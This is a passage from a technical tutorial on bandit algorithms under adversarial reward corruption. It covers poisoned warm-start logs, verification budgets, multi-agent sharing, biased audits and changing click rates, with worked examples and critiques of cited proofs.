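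The question appears to be still open for a single learner with a verification budget facing a strong attacker when C is unknown, though later papers come close. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) gives several cooperating learners a shared verification budget and the attacker a contamination budget. The attacker sees each learner's choice and whether that learner has decided to verify. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) handles strong attackers when the true rewards themselves may change over time, but it has no verified rewards and assumes that the learner knows C. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that if most of the feedback in some contexts is hostile, no estimate based on that feedback alone can succeed, and it uses occasional audits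 to learn when to trust the feedback.

In Rangi and colleagues' model, a verified round reveals only the true reward. In practice, a log audit usually shows the reported reward as well, so it also reveals whether someone has altered the report. If 3,000 of a million reports are false, 1,000 audits at random times have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the attacker cannot tell which visits the site will audit. However, the site has to spread these audits over the whole run, while the capped rule needs its checks at the beginning.

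## Checking the assumptions before relying on the guarantee

The recovery results assume that the learner starts without false data, verifies from the first round and uses only its own rewards. They also assume that every check returns exactly the true reward and that the arms' mean rewards never change. When one of these assumptions fails, even Secure-ETC can lose tens of thousands of clicks in the running example. Biased checks and changing click rates are the most dangerous because Secure-ETC cannot detect either. Near ties and unknown horizons are less serious because they mainly affect the number of checks.

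### Poisoned history

Many learners start with existing data. A site that has already shown both articles for a week may load the stored clicks into UCB to skip most of the exploration. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such a *warm start*. The attacker adds fake records to the log before the site launches the learner and does nothing afterwards. Each record names an arm and a reward within the normal range, and the size of the attack is the number of records added. The attacker sees the genuine log, knows the algorithm and the horizon, and wants UCB to choose the target arm in every live round.

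Fake low rewards pull down a rival arm's average, and because UCB counts them as tries, they also shrink its bonus. If the target arm's mean is well above zero, the attacker needs only these fake rewards, on the order of K log T in total. In the running example, an attacker who knows that the worse article has a click rate of 0.5 only has to bring the better article's score below 0.5. This takes about 125 fake non-clicks with the bonus that Zeng and colleagues use, and about 440 with the wider one used so far. The site then never shows the better article and loses nearly 200,000 clicks, even though every live reward is genuine.

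If the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the attacker has to promote the target as well. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker wants to hold the target's average at ρ. Genuine rewards keep diluting the fake ones, so it takes about ρT fake rewards of 1 to last the whole run. Each rival's bonus must also fall below ρ, which takes 9σ² log T/ρ² fake zeros, where σ² is a bound on the variance (1/4 for clicks). The total is

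ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ².

The first term grows with ρ and the second falls. At the best ρ, the total is of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3), and two-thirds of the records go to the target. Zeng and colleagues prove that, to leading order, no attack of this kind on UCB can succeed with fewer records.

An attacker who doesn't know the target's mean has to allow for the possibility that it is low. With only five genuine records per article, the confidence interval for the worse article's click rate reaches down to 0. The published attack then adds about 41,000 fake clicks for that article and 15,000 fake non-clicks for the other.

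Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They counted a rating of four or more as a reward of 1 and anything lower as 0. They chose *Glitter* as the target because it had the lowest nonzero share of good ratings, 11 out of 669. The rivals were the most-rated of the other films, and each film had five genuine records. UCB chose *Glitter* in every live round of every repetition. For ten films and a million rounds, their formulas give about 125,000 fake records.

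For comparison, an attacker altered live rewards and reported 0 for every rival film. Over a million rounds, UCB still chose rivals nearly half the time. *Glitter*'s mean reward is only 0.016, so UCB needs to try a rival about 115,000 times to detect the difference, and doing that for all nine rivals would take more than a million rounds. The poisoned log avoids this problem by raising the target film's rewards.

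The same approach and two-to-one split work against Thompson sampling. Against ε-greedy, the attack cost is of order √(TK log T), and the attacker divides the records equally between the target and its rivals.

The site may never discover from live data that the log is false, because the learner doesn't show the article that the log misrepresents. The site can check the log by showing each article to 50 live visitors, whatever its score, which loses about 10 clicks. If the log contains hundreds of non-clicks for an article that 35 of the 50 visitors click on, something is wrong with the log. The site should also compare the number of stored records with its number of past visits, since 56,000 invented records are hard to hide in a small log.

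The simplest remedy is to discard the log. If the live rewards are genuine, a learner that never uses the log is unaffected by the attack, so it has its clean regret, about 550 clicks for UCB, and needs no verified rewards. If someone may be altering live rewards too, the site should run Secure-ETC from the beginning and must not count stored records as verified.

Discarding a genuine log loses little. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) cites an earlier result that a logarithmic amount of genuine past data reduces regret from logarithmic to constant. In the running example, the log can therefore save at most about 550 clicks, while trusting a poisoned one loses nearly 200,000. Starting afresh has the lower expected loss unless the chance of poisoning is below about 0.3%.

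A site can keep some of the benefit in two ways. If it has trustworthy server records of old visits, it can draw past showings from those records and use them as verified rewards. It still has to do the checks but loses no further clicks, and invented visits drop out because the server has no record of them. The other option is MIN-UCB, a 2024 method by Cheung and Lyu that uses a limit on the log's bias to decide whether to use the log, but a site that suspects poisoning rarely has a limit it can trust.

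### An attack discovered partway through

Suppose a site has run ordinary UCB for s visitors when it finds out that someone has been altering the rewards. It should discard all unverified rewards and run Secure-ETC for the remaining T − s visitors. The proof for Secure-ETC makes no assumption about earlier rounds, so it applies from the restart. Total regret is at most

Δ_max·s + (regret of Secure-ETC over T − s rounds),

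where Δ_max is the largest gap. The second term is logarithmic, but the first is already lost. The total stays of order log T only if the site discovers the attack within order log T rounds.

After 500,000 visitors, the site has lost up to 100,000 clicks. The restart loses about 300 more and adds some 3,000 checks. Discovering the attack 1,530 visitors earlier would save as many clicks as the restart loses, so a site that wants to limit its losses should improve detection before trying to make the restart more efficient.

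Near the end of the run, a restart may lose more clicks than it recovers. If each check counts as one lost click, a restart loses the equivalent of about 3,400 clicks. It is worthwhile if the site expects at least 17,000 more visitors and the attacker has been promoting the worse article. With Chernoff's stopping test, about 5,600 more visitors are enough.

Random audits are a poor way to find this kind of attack. The zeroing attack alters only about 310 rewards in a million, so 1,000 checks at random times have about a 27% chance of hitting at least one of them. Checking the article that the learner has abandoned works much better. If its true click rate is 0.7, three verified showings have a 97% chance of producing at least one click, although the reports contain none. Against the subtler attack, which reports a click rate of 0.3, about 20 verified showings are usually enough to reveal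 the discrepancy. If the article really is worse, those 20 showings lose only about four clicks.

Statistical tests on the reported rewards can help too, but passing one doesn't prove that the data are genuine. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces a test that easily detects earlier attacks on UCB and ε-greedy. It then presents an attack that escapes the test under certain conditions on the arms and the first reward.

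### Data shared between learners

Several sites may show the same articles and pool what they learn. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* studies N learners, called agents, that each choose an arm in each of T rounds. Each reward is a list of up to d numbers, such as speed, reliability and energy use, and a fixed formula combines them into one score. When each reward is a single number, each agent faces the ordinary bandit problem. *Team regret* is the sum of the agents' regrets.

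A *global corruption budget* Γ limits the attacker's total contamination across agents and rounds. If a reward consists of several numbers, its contamination is the largest change to any one of them. The attacker acts after seeing each agent's choice. The agents share a verification budget ν.

The paper compares three ways of communicating:

- **Raw rewards:** every agent broadcasts each reward, and all the others add it to their own data.
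- **Summaries:** agents broadcast their totals and counts for each arm, and everyone uses the combined average.
- **Recommendations:** agents broadcast only the name of an arm.

The paper measures harm by multiplying each alteration by the number of separate estimates that use it. Under raw sharing, all N agents' estimates use the altered reward, so the *effective corruption* is NΓ. Under the other two, it is Γ. Theorem 1 bounds team regret, up to logarithmic factors, by a term of order √(KNT) plus the effective corruption. By Theorem 2, raw sharing can't avoid the factor of N.

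The comparison between raw rewards and summaries is flawed, because every agent averages the same rewards under both methods. If ten sites have 5,000 showings of an article between them, each site gets the same click rate whether it adds up the individual clicks or ten subtotals. An altered click moves that average by 1/5,000 in both cases. The factor of N enters because the paper's confidence intervals under raw sharing allow for NΓ, when Γ is enough. Agents that use these intervals will explore too much, which may be why raw sharing did worse in the paper's simulations.

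The proof of Theorem 2 has a related error. Its attacker hides a gap of NΓ/(8NT) by altering rewards of the better arm. Over as many as NT choices, this takes an expected corruption of up to NΓ/8, but the proof uses Γ/8. If the attacker stays within the budget, the same argument gives a lower bound of order Γ. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, also let agents share corrupted rewards. When every agent can use every arm, corruption adds only order Γ to their algorithm's team regret, even without Γ as an input.

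With recommendations, each agent learns only from its own rewards, but the proof of Theorem 1 treats those rewards as pooled, so it doesn't establish the claimed bound for this method. Without pooling, each agent has less data and must allow for the attacker spending all of Γ on that agent.

Whether the agents pool their data does matter. Suppose ten sites run ordinary UCB with a million visitors each. If they learn separately, an attacker has to delete about 310 clicks at each site, or 3,100 in total, to mislead them all. If they pool their rewards, about 360 deletions mislead all ten, and together they lose nearly two million clicks. But pooling helps learners that widen their intervals to allow for a known Γ, because the team incurs the extra regret from the wider intervals only once, while ten separate learners each incur it in full.

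Theorem 3 describes what verification restores. Agents broadcast their verified rewards and keep a common confidence interval for each arm. Once one arm's interval lies above all the others, they all commit to that arm. If each reward is a single number, a sufficient verification budget for an error probability of δ is

ν = 8K log(2KNT/δ)/Δ_min²,

The theorem states that team regret is then independent of Γ, even if the attacker can alter a fixed share of all the rewards.

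The guarantee needs one more condition because its proof assumes that unverified rounds before the commitment add no more regret than they would on clean data. Agents choose arms in those rounds using poisoned rewards, so the attacker can steer their choices. The guarantee holds if every agent verifies every round until the team commits, which makes the method a shared version of Secure-ETC.

For ten sites with a million visitors each and δ = 1/(NT), the intervals typically separate after about 1,680 checks of each article. The team makes 3,360 checks and loses 336 clicks in all, while ten separate learners would make about 30,600 checks and lose about 3,060 clicks. If the team verifies only one visit in ten while it explores, it needs the same number of checks, but the attacker controls about 30,000 visits in the meantime and can make the team lose another 6,000 clicks.

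The paper's simulation used 20 arms, five numbers per reward, up to 20 agents and 10,000 rounds, with Γ proportional to the total number of choices. Regret fell sharply once the verification budget passed the threshold in the theorem. Agents that did not share verified results still had large regret.

All of this requires honest agents and audiences with the same tastes. A compromised site could broadcast invented rewards and label them as verified, and a site with a different readership could honestly report a click rate that is wrong for everyone else. In either case, the site's verified averages would differ from the others' by more than chance would explain, and the team should leave that site out until it knows the reason. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) gives an algorithm that remains robust when an unknown share of the agents may choose arms arbitrarily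 and send false messages.

### Verification that is slightly wrong

Verified rewards can be wrong, because server logs miss clicks and auditors make mistakes. Suppose the average of each arm's verified rewards may differ from that arm's true mean by up to η, however many rewards the learner checks. The following argument isn't in Rangi and colleagues' paper, which assumes exact verification.

Take two problems. In the first, the articles have click rates of m + η and m − η, and in the second the two rates are swapped. The verification error lowers the better article's rate by η and raises the other's by η, so both appear to have a rate of m. If the attacker makes unverified rewards uninformative, the learner sees the same thing in both problems. Every choice is wrong in one of them, so in at least one problem half of the choices are wrong on average. Each wrong choice loses 2η, which gives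 a regret of at least

2η × T/2 = ηT.

If the error η is two percentage points, the loss is 20,000 clicks in a million visits. Secure-ETC can lose up to about twice as many, since it may commit to an article that is nearly 2η worse than the best one.

When the gap is above 2η, the learner can still find the better article, but the gap may look as small as Δ − 2η. In the running example with η = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 can look like 0.1. Secure-ETC then makes about 13,400 checks instead of 3,060 and loses 1,340 clicks instead of 306. If η is above 0.1, the ranking can be wrong no matter how many rewards the site verifies.

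Bias matters only if it differs between arms. If the server log misses 5% of all clicks, click rates of 0.7 and 0.5 appear as 0.665 and 0.475, and the ranking is still right. A site should therefore audit both articles in the same way, even if a better method is available for one of them.

The attacker may also control some of the checks. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where each reward has a fixed probability of being replaced by an adversary, and notes that each arm's mean is then only partially identifiable. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) observes that replacing a share ε of rewards between 0 and 1 moves their mean by at most ε. An attacker who controls one check in six can make both articles appear to have a click rate of 0.583, and one who controls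 a larger share can reverse their ranking.

To detect a bias, the site has to compare the channel's reports with outcomes it already knows, since repeated checks through the same channel won't reveal one. It can, for instance, make test visits of its own and record whether it clicked. If the channel gets 1% of visits wrong, 300 test visits have a 95% chance of showing at least one error. The site can use such tests to estimate η for each article. It should stop verifying once the random error is small compared with η, because further checks would only measure the biased rate more precisely.

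### Click rates that change

Interest in an article can fade within hours, but Rangi and colleagues assume that each arm's reward distribution stays the same. Suppose the two articles' click rates swap after 500,000 visitors. Secure-ETC has already committed and ignores all further rewards, so it keeps showing the article that is now worse and loses 100,000 clicks. The 2022 version of Secure-UCB does the same once it skips a verification.

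Watching the unverified rewards doesn't solve this. An attacker can keep reporting the old click rate after the true one has fallen, or fake repeated falls to make the site explore again each time. Even genuine rewards from the article on display don't show whether the other article has improved.

The last problem exists even without an attacker. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that the less a learner explores, the longer it may stay with a bad arm after a change. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) proves that S changes can force a regret of order √(ST). The proof uses one arm whose loss is always 1/2 and another whose loss is either 1 or 0. Each time a learner tries the second arm while it is bad, it adds 1/2 to its regret, but if it stops trying that arm, it won't notice when the arm becomes good.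 These losses aren't random, so collecting more data about the current arm doesn't help.

Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, similarly finds that low reward variance makes estimation easier, but the learner must still monitor arms that may improve while it isn't pulling them. For one family of problems, Zhang calculates exactly how much more a learner can lose after a change if it must keep its regret lower when nothing changes.

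The simplest protection is to run the exploration phase of Secure-ETC again every W visitors, using only new verified rewards. In the running example, each exploration loses about 306 clicks. After a change, the site shows the wrong article for at most about W visitors. With S changes, the total loss is at most about

306·T/W + 0.2·S·W.

For a single change, the best W is about 39,000. The site then explores 26 times, makes about 78,000 checks and loses up to 15,600 clicks. In general, the loss at the best W is of order √(S·T·log T), which is close to the lower bound. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) lists the same order for a version of UCB that uses only recent rewards. The number of checks also grows like √(T log T), so a logarithmic number of verified rewards is no longer enough.

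A site can lose fewer clicks by running small spot tests. Every 10,000 visitors, it verifies 100 showings of each article, and it runs a full exploration only if the article it had rejected comes out ahead. Each test loses 20 clicks. If the click rates swap once, the tests lose about 2,000 clicks and the delay in detecting the swap loses up to 2,000 more, while the site makes about 20,000 routine checks. Each test misses a swap only about once in 600 times, and false alarms are equally rare. But this design relies on a gap near 0.2 between the click rates. At a gap of 0.05, about a quarter of the tests would raise a false alarm.

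The interval between tests should be longer for longer planned runs, because at a fixed interval the number of tests is proportional to T. Merlis and colleagues make the same point about unnecessary queries in general, which lead to a linear total loss even if the loss from each one is almost zero.

Gradual drift with a capped number of checks is harder still. The model in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) fits this case. It has a known query budget B and a limit V on total drift, which is the largest change in any arm's mean between consecutive rounds, summed over all rounds. The model has no attacker, but its queries correspond to checks, as in the bandits with paid observations.

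A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the site divides the run into equal periods, each a share x of the whole, and spreads its B checks evenly. Choosing from the checks in one period loses about √(K/(Bx)) per round, and drift within the periods adds about Vx. At the best x, the total loss is of order

T·(KV/B)^(1/3).

To halve this loss, the site needs eight times as many checks, rather than the four times as many it would need if click rates were fixed. The site can estimate how fast its click rates change by comparing verified averages from different days. If the change is large, it should reserve most of its checks for later in the run.

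### Checks that reveal only tampering

A channel that needs fewer resources may let the site detect whether someone altered a reward without revealing the true value, as when a digital signature no longer matches its record. Rangi and colleagues propose this *partial feedback verification* for future research and give no algorithm or result for it.

When rewards are clicks, a check that shows only whether a report was altered is as good as full verification. The reported value must be 0 or 1, so if someone has altered a reported non-click, the visitor clicked. Secure-ETC can reverse every altered report and proceed as before, with the same number of checks.

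When rewards can take more than two values, as ratings can, an altered report could stand for any of several true values. Dropping the altered rewards and averaging the rest can bias the estimate, because a strong attacker chooses which rewards remain. If the attacker alters every high rating, only low ones will be left to average.

The learner can still calculate upper and lower limits for an arm's average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it computes the average twice, counting every altered reward as 0 and then as 1. If the attacker has altered 10% of the checked rewards, the two averages differ by 0.1. The learner can rank the arms if their ranges, widened to allow for chance, don't overlap. But if the attacker alters nearly every reward, the range covers nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1. The learner can then detect the attack but can't identify the best arm, so no number of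 checks can guarantee recovery from an unlimited attack.
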